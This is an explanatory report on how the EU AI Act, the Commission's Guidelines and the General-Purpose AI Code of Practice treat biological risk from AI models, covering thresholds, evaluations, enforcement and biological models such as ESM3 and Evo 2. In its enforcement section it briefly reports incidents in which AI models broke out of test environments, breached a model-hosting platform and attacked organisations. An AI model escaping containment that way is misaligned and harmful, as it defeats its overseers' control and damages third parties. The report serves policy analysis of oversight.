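# How the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treat biological risk

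## What does the AI Act say about biological risk, and who enforces it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. One concern behind it is that an AI model might let more people attempt a biological attack, or help attackers do more harm than they could alone. The Act treats such help as a possible "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop these models and place them on the EU market, must deal with that risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them.

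No binding article of the Act mentions biological weapons. Readers have to infer the Act's requirements on biological risk from a set of definitions, a passage in the preamble, a classification rule and a list of obligations.

### From the definitions to the duty

The definitions are in Article 3. Their current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as the EU amended it in July 2026. Under point 63, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Point 64 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This threshold rises as the leading models improve,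 which makes it a somewhat awkward fit for biological risk, because how much a model helps a would-be attacker depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with other current models.

Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, among other things, "public health, safety, public security". Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help would clearly harm public health and public security. The word "specific" is more open to dispute, because a provider could argue that the risk does not come from high-impact capabilities if someone could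 get the same help from a textbook or a much weaker model.

The AI Act mentions biological risk by name in recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explained their reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" (CBRN risks) among the dangers that need attention. It gives the example that "barriers to entry" could be lowered, "including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use". This covers the fear that more people will be able to try to make or use such weapons. Because the words "such as" mark this as only an example, the recital also leaves room for the fear that a capable group could do more damage. The list is open to additions, since the legislators described these as risks that "international approaches" had "so far identified". They also wrote that systemic risk grows with a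 model's capabilities and reach, and that access to tools and "the potential to remove guardrails" affect it.

A recital helps readers interpret an article, but under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice it has no binding force of its own, so it cannot create a duty that is not in the articles.

The European Commission's *Article 51* text gives two ways for a model to fall under the extra duties. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total is a rough measure of the computing used to train the model. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel,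 a body of independent experts.

Training compute is a practical measure because a provider can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor guide to biological risk because the figure is the same whether the training data included a great deal of virology or none. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The July 2026 amendment did not change the threshold, though the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes it as "currently under review".

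Under the second route, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act). They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, performance on benchmarks, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Point (d) also lists "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)". Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. The Commission can therefore count a model's ability to read or write them as a reason to designate it, even if its training compute fell below 10^25 FLOP. But the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, and it is harder to say whether models trained mainly on biological data meet that condition.

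Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 applies. According to the wording in compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
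- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *General-Purpose AI Models (Articles 51-56)* also lists cybersecurity, the remaining duty. Cybersecurity matters for biological risk because a thief who copied a model could run it without the provider's safeguards.

The duty to address biological risk thus comes from reading these provisions together. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, Article 3(65) defines those risks to include large-scale harm to public health and security, and recital 110 shows that the legislators had biological weapons in mind. The reading is strong because the words "public health" and "public security" would cover a deliberate epidemic even without the recital. The European Commission shares this reading. Its notice on the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing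 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents" among the harms these providers must address.

The Act does not specify how much help to an attacker is too much, which tests a provider should run, or which safeguards would be enough. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 55 in many ways, some far more demanding than others.

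### Exclusions and special cases

National security remains the responsibility of the member states. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A government's own biodefence tool could therefore fall outside the Act, but having an army among its customers would not by itself exempt a commercial model. The wording of the exemption covers only AI systems, meaning finished products, and not the models inside them.

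The Act's Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that their makers built and brought into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This matters in biology, where many specialised models come from university groups. Because research must be the sole purpose, the Act still covers a general-purpose chatbot that biologists use for research.

The Act is less clear about work done before release. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 refers to risks that stem from development, and Recital 97, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also suggests that work before release may be covered. The recital exempts providers from the model rules when they use their own model for certain purely internal purposes, but is stricter about models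 with systemic risk because of "their potential significantly negative effects". Suppose a company has finished training a model that could give real help with a biological weapon, and its staff use the model for months before release. On a broad reading of Article 2(8), the company does not yet have to assess the model, but on a reading that gives weight to Article 55, the assessment should already have begun.

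Publishing a model openly does not remove the duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* text relieves providers of some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public, but this exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". That limit is important for biological risk because anyone who downloads a model's parameters can try to strip out its safeguards, and the provider cannot recall the copies.

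The European Commission explains in its FAQ that the Act will apply only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

### The Act, the Code and the Guidelines

Three EU documents address these duties, but only the Act binds providers. It is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. It sets out a procedure for assessing and reducing systemic risks, including CBRN risks, and providers that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Providers that don't sign have the same obligations under the Act, but Article 55(2) requires them to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. This probably changes how much work it takes to demonstrate compliance.

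The Commission's Guidelines, also from July 2025, set out how it understands the scope of the rules, including which models count as general-purpose and who counts as a provider. The Commission will follow them in practice, but they are non-binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

None of these documents requires a company to get a licence before releasing an AI model, whereas a new medicine must be authorised before it can be sold in the EU. The company must assess the risks, put its safeguards in place and notify the Commission if the model crosses the threshold, but it may then release the model without waiting for an answer. If the company's biological testing was poor, the Commission may find out only after the model is in use.

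### The AI Office's powers

Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Enforcement decisions are formally the Commission's because, under Article 3(47), references to the AI Office mean the Commission.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating powers. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. This could matter a good deal for biological risk, because outside specialists could test a model directly and the Office would not have to rely on the provider's results.

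Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to comply with its obligations or add safeguards. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If a provider offers commitments during talks with the Commission, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. Providers face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

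Staffing is a weak point. Shortly before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). They have to cover every systemic risk, including biological risk, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 60 experts on the Scientific Panel add to the Office's capacity by advising it, but they do not replace permanent staff.

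### Enforcement so far

The Commission acted quickly and focused on hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July.

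Within four weeks of gaining its powers, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as their subjects. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her and relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

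The EU may formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Neither the Commission nor the press has tied any of these steps to biological risk. The requests may still cover it, because external evaluation and monitoring of use can also detect biological misuse, but the companies' replies are not public. The planned investigations could matter for biology indirectly. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that Article 2(8) therefore excludes them from the Act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure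 of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view and the courts uphold it, a provider would find it hard to argue that its duty to assess biological risk begins only at release.

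## What must a provider do about biological risk under the Code of Practice?

The Code's safety chapter specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation (*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official text). CBRN risk covers "attacks or accidents" that a model enables. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

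The Code is more explicit than the Act, because Recital 110 gives only lower barriers as its example. The Code is also wider, because it could cover a laboratory accident that resulted from a model's bad advice. It does not specify how large a change must be to count as "significant", and most of the difficult judgements in the procedure depend on that.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list. Many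 signatories have no model in the systemic-risk class, and the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would ever have to follow the safety chapter.

Companies that do not sign the Code are still bound by Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that they carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for Meta, which did not sign. For signatories, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signatories may also withdraw at any time.

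### One model's path through the procedure

A signatory training a chatbot model more capable than any it has sold before needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that explains how it assesses risk, which risk tiers it uses and, in outline, which safeguards go with each tier. The chapter also requires the company to forecast when a model will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must approve the Framework at least two weeks before release. During training, it runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. Signatories have therefore agreed to begin assessing risk before release, however the courts read Article 2(8).

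The company must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. For most risks, it first works out whether the model poses them, but it must always identify CBRN as a systemic risk and analyse it. It then writes scenarios of how harm could occur. For example, a person without laboratory training might use the model as a tutor, or a skilled team might use it to get past a technical obstacle. The company decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail.

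Next, the provider tests the model. The Code's example methods include question sets, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. Under Appendix 3, testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could. A model that refuses dangerous questions can look harmless until someone gets around the refusals, so testers should, where appropriate, have a version with as few safeguards as possible. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

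Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators often get limited access, information and time in practice. The paper also criticises the Code for not specifying what "appropriate" access means. Appendix 3 lists some of what evaluators may need, such as the model's written reasoning and raw outputs, but it also qualifies that list with "as appropriate".

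The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a label such as "moderate". Measure 4.1 requires the provider to compare the result with its risk tiers, which must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider must use tiers for CBRN risks, though it may use different criteria for some other risks. It must also leave a safety margin, in case the tests missed something, the model improves after the assessment or someone defeats the safeguards.

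Providers set these tiers themselves. The Code contains no common scale for biological capability and no level at which a provider must keep a model off the market. Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria, which it must justify to the AI Office. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.

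The safeguards might include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, training the model to refuse, or limiting some functions to vetted users. They must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. The chapter also requires protection against theft of the model. At a minimum, the company must plan for insiders and for a criminal group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum does not explicitly include states, but the company must also consider "other expected threat actors".

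A company should give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It contains the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. National security law may require redactions. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version first. A company generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

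Monitoring continues after release. The company gathers evidence of misuse and gives some outside researchers free access, including to a version with few safeguards. If the model contributes to serious harm, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
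| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. After a biological attack, reaching that point could take weeks, because investigators would first have to recognise that the outbreak was deliberate and then trace where the attackers got help.

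An attempt that the provider stops in time does not trigger the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The Code calls a case that could have become a serious incident a "near miss". A near miss can oblige a provider to update its Model Report, but only if it materially undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable, and the update is due only "within a reasonable amount of time". This seems a real gap for biological risk, since thwarted attempts are the evidence a regulator would most want to see early.

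### The exceptions

A company can skip parts of the procedure if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must raise no materially different risk scenario. The company then does not have to use outside evaluators for that model or publish a summary of its report. This saves work on smaller versions of existing models, and a model that advances the state of the art in biology could not qualify. The weak point is that any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the procedure, so long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

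A company may also release a model without an outside evaluation if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the added uncertainty. Few people are expert in both dangerous biology and testing AI, so this could happen fairly often.

The last exception lets a company forgo the Code's security measures against theft for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing. But the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model could be weaker overall yet better at biology. The exception also covers more models as openly available models improve. The company must still guard against misuse by the model's own users.

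### What an uplift study can show

The most thorough public example of an uplift study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

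In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, against 6.6 percent in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and having only four successes in one group and five in the other made a significant result very unlikely. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to complete more steps of each task. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants struggled to get accurate answers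 on one task that required analysing genetic sequences.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reached a more worrying conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to, because writing a plan differs from carrying out a whole sequence of laboratory work by hand. The Code lets providers measure either, so a provider that measured plans might conclude that its model had "significantly" lowered the barriers, while one that measured finished laboratory work might not.

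A trial on this scale also takes too long for any company to run one for every release. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published six months later, while Anthropic released new models in June, July, September and November 2026. Providers will rely mostly on quicker tests, which have a less certain connection to real laboratory work. The trial's results also cannot be used to assess the models of December 2026, which are far more capable than those its participants used.

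### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's recent decisions show how a provider applies its own tiers. It publishes its reasoning in public system cards, which are separate from the Model Reports that go to the AI Office. Its lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help for people with basic technical training who seek known chemical or biological weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns help for experts and weapons that do not yet exist. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark for biological refusals, notes that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.8 above CB-1 and below CB-2.

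Anthropic has reached the same verdict on later models, but with less confidence. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it again placed its model below CB-2, but considered the judgement much less clear than before and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same result in its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and, with some uncertainty, in its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

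Threshold decisions depend heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR's external review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 found that the CB-2 decision rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and concluded that its strategic judgement and ideas were weak. These exercises probably come closer to the real question than a quiz does, but they are slow and hard for others to repeat. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, so that a company would act when a model removes a particular obstacle, without waiting for proof that it can help from start to finish.

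Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas, an outside tracker of company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the older version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires that the model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though the new wording reads like a higher threshold. The Code allows such changes if the company records and explains them in its Framework. The AI Office can ask for better reasons, but it has no fixed scale for checking the new threshold.

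Other companies define their risk tiers differently. OpenAI, for instance, classes GPT-5.5 as "High" in a combined biological and chemical category, which does not correspond exactly to CB-1 or CB-2. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees an emerging consensus that the critical threshold is meaningful help for non-experts. That would make the lower tiers roughly comparable, but it would help less in comparing tiers that concern expert teams and new weapons, where Anthropic's judgements are now the least certain.

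### Too much discretion?

In October 2026, the research organisation GovAI complained mainly about providers' discretion. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' results are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. GovAI also criticises providers for testing mainly the version of a model that ordinary customers use, and finds it hard to see how they monitor and respond to new evidence of biological risk.

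Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model in two versions, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while approved biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. This kind of "trusted access" programme lets researchers do legitimate work that the safeguards would block, but its safety depends on checking who the customers are and what they do. The Code requires providers to describe each version and how its risks differ. GovAI also wants them to evaluate the biological risks of trusted access specifically.

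Its other priorities are:

- set procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risk after release;
- published tests of how well safeguards withstand attempted biological misuse;
- a named response for each capability threshold, where the Code requires only a "high-level description" of safeguards;
- a standard format for reporting uplift.

There is a reasonable case for leaving providers some freedom. The science is unsettled, as the two British and American findings on novices show, and a test fixed by rule in 2025 might already be measuring the wrong thing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points to the Code's graduated approach, in which the results of lighter tests determine whether a provider must do more. Strict safeguards also hinder medicine and research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's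 biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced false alarms by having Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. A rigid rule could have slowed that correction.

These are good reasons not to prescribe every test, but weaker reasons for letting each company report its results in its own way. Two providers can use different methods and still state who took part, what help they had and how much better they did. The same applies to safeguards. An earlier GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

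The AI Office is building some capacity of its own to monitor CBRN risks. In February 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) announced that a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, had won a three-year contract to help the Office do this. SecureBio will supply existing biological tests, develop new ones and measure how human experts perform on them. GovAI is also a member of the consortium, so it has an interest in the kind of standardised assessment it recommends. However, anyone can check its main criticisms against the text of the Code.

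Common tests would let the Office compare models directly, even if their providers had chosen different tiers, but the Office still wouldn't learn what providers see in their usage logs after release. To get that information, and to get reports in a standard format, it would probably have to issue guidance or revise the Code, which it has promised to review at least every two years.

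## Are AI models trained on biological data covered?

The AI Act mostly does not cover AI models trained on biological data, as the Commission currently reads it. The duty to assess biological risk applies only to providers of general-purpose models, and the Guidelines tie that status largely to the ability to generate language, images or video. The provider of a model that designs proteins or DNA may therefore have no such duty, however much the model might help an attacker. The Act is less clear than the Guidelines, and some researchers think the Commission could read it more broadly.

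### What ESM3 and Evo 2 do

A biological AI model learns patterns in proteins, DNA or other biological data, much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model handles a protein's chain of amino acids, three-dimensional shape and biological function together. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest. By repeating this process, the user can design a new protein. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, does similar work with DNA. Anyone can download Evo 2 or the smallest version of ESM3, but EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions only through its own servers, with safety filters.

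Models trained on biological data may pose a different danger from chatbots. Hopkins (2025), a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that a chatbot mainly lets more people attempt an attack, by explaining methods and helping with laboratory problems. A biological model could instead increase the worst harm an attack could cause, for example by helping a skilled group make a disease more contagious or more deadly. Hopkins presents this partly as a danger of future models. The Code lists both dangers but applies only to general-purpose models.

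There is some evidence that people could misuse today's models. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), cites work in which researchers got Evo 2 to produce sequences closely resembling those of dangerous human pathogens. An attacker would still have to make a pathogen from such a sequence and test whether it works.

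### The Guidelines' test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video (paragraph 17). This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

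Paragraph 19 explains the emphasis on language. Models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "[n]o other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Under paragraph 20, a model that passes the test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails may still be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks well.

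The Guidelines give examples of models outside the rules, but none is a biological model. The examples include a model that only transcribes speech, even though it can generate text and used 10^24 FLOP, and models trained specifically to play chess or to simulate "weather patterns or physical systems".

If "language" means human language, ESM3 and Evo 2 both fail the test in paragraph 17. ESM3 accepts keywords that describe a protein's function, but it returns an amino-acid sequence or a set of coordinates, and Evo 2 returns DNA. The two models could then be covered only under the exception in paragraph 20.

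The test had not changed by spring 2026. In April, the European Commission repeated it in its FAQ, adding that it is "not an absolute rule". In May, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the version of 18 July 2025.

### Which version of ESM3 passes the compute threshold?

Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the threshold. They cite Hayes and colleagues, who developed the model. The figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, as a formula in the Guidelines helps to show. For many large language models, training compute is approximately

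C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the small units into which developers split the data. If a model goes through the same data several times, every pass counts. The table applies the formula to the three sizes of ESM3, using the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report.

| Parameters | FLOP for one pass | Passes needed for 10^23 FLOP | Passes needed for 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
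|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (open) | 6.5 × 10^21 | about 15 | about 165 |
| 7 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 | about 3 | about 33 |
| 98 billion | 4.5 × 10^23 | less than 1 | about 2.4 |

The open version would have needed about 165 passes through the data to use that much compute, which is hard to believe for a dataset this size. Hopkins also gives 10^24 FLOP for the largest version.

The correction matters legally because the downloadable version probably falls below 10^23 FLOP and so fails both parts of the test, while the largest version fails only the language part. If the Commission decided that protein sequences count as language, the largest version, which EvolutionaryScale keeps on its own servers, would be covered. The downloadable version, which nobody can recall, probably still would not be.

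The Commission's first proposal came closer to including the open version. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that the draft threshold was 10^22 FLOP, which the open version would have exceeded with two passes. The Commission explained in a footnote that it did not want to base the threshold on its examples below 10^23 FLOP, which came from non-commercial groups that had trained models only for research. Universities and non-profit groups also build many biological models.

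### Could the Act cover them anyway?

Hopkins suggests two ways the AI Office could bring biological models within scope. The first is to treat protein and DNA sequences as language, since paragraph 17 does not specify human language. The Guidelines give this some support by counting computer code as text. But the reasoning in paragraph 19 weighs against it, because ESM3 cannot use amino acids to discuss subjects such as law or history. The Commission also stated explicitly that code and speech count, and it could easily have added biological sequences, which Annex XIII of the Act already mentions.

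Her other argument, based on paragraph 20, is more promising because it relies on the Act's own definition. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict a protein's shape, find a sequence that fits a given shape and suggest what a protein does. These may be "distinct tasks" or variations on one task. The Act does not settle this, and Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, points out that the Guidelines leave "significant generality" undefined too.

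Recital 98 of the Act supports the case for coverage, since it suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. Self-supervision means learning by predicting missing parts of the data. ESM3 learns this way, and even its open version has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99, however, gives only text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible output. The weather example in the Guidelines also weakens the case, since a weather model may forecast rain, wind and temperature and still have a narrow purpose.

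Biologists often think of these models as general. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in a "general-purpose" category with the leading language models. That label describes their breadth within biology, and it is legally unresolved whether such breadth is enough to make them general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

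Hopkins also argues that narrow biological models should qualify as general-purpose if people can combine them, for instance by passing one model's output to another that predicts how dangerous it is. The argument gives good reason to worry about combinations, but it is a weak interpretation of the definition. Article 3(63) requires a model to perform many tasks and, separately, to be suitable for use in other systems. Almost any model with a useful output would meet the second condition without necessarily meeting the first.

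General-purpose status would not be enough to trigger the duty to assess biological risk. The largest version of ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would probably have to designate it as a model with systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission could do so, because ESM3 is among the most advanced models for protein design and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences in its criteria for designation. That mention suggests the legislators were thinking about biology, but they may have had in mind a chatbot that can read and write DNA, so it does not prove that they meant to include models that work only with biological sequences.

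The Act also measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 is far behind those models in most respects but may be ahead of many of them in protein design, and the Act does not specify whether one exceptional ability is enough. The Commission could instead designate a model for having "an impact equivalent" to that of the most advanced models. This seems to suit a specialised model better, but the Commission would need evidence of that impact.

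### How much does the gap matter?

Researchers disagree about whether biological models make attacks much easier today. Peppin et al. (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, doubt that current models add much to the real-world risk and find the available evidence thin. Qureshi and colleagues answer with a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

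Small gains at several steps might matter because the chances of completing each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has an even chance at each of the seven steps, which gives it an overall chance of 0.5^7, or about 0.8 percent. If a model raises the chance at four steps to 75 percent, the overall chance becomes about 4 percent, five times as high. But if one of the other steps has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the same help leaves the overall chance below 0.01 percent. The disagreement is largely about how hard the remaining steps are. Qureshi and colleagues admit that their ratings are subjective and that their chain combines practical obstacles, such as laboratory access, into a single step.

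Doubts about today's risk do not necessarily justify leaving biological models out. Peppin et al. recommend focusing on models built or adapted for biology, rather than on all general-purpose models. The Guidelines draw almost the opposite line. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, also thinks that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots, but expects them to need a distinct policy response.

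A more practical objection is that regulation could hinder research. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the example of tools that predict how deadly or contagious a new virus is. These tools can guide vaccine development, but an attacker could also use them to design a more harmful variant. NTI proposes basing access on each tool's level of risk, which would leave low-risk tools easy to obtain.

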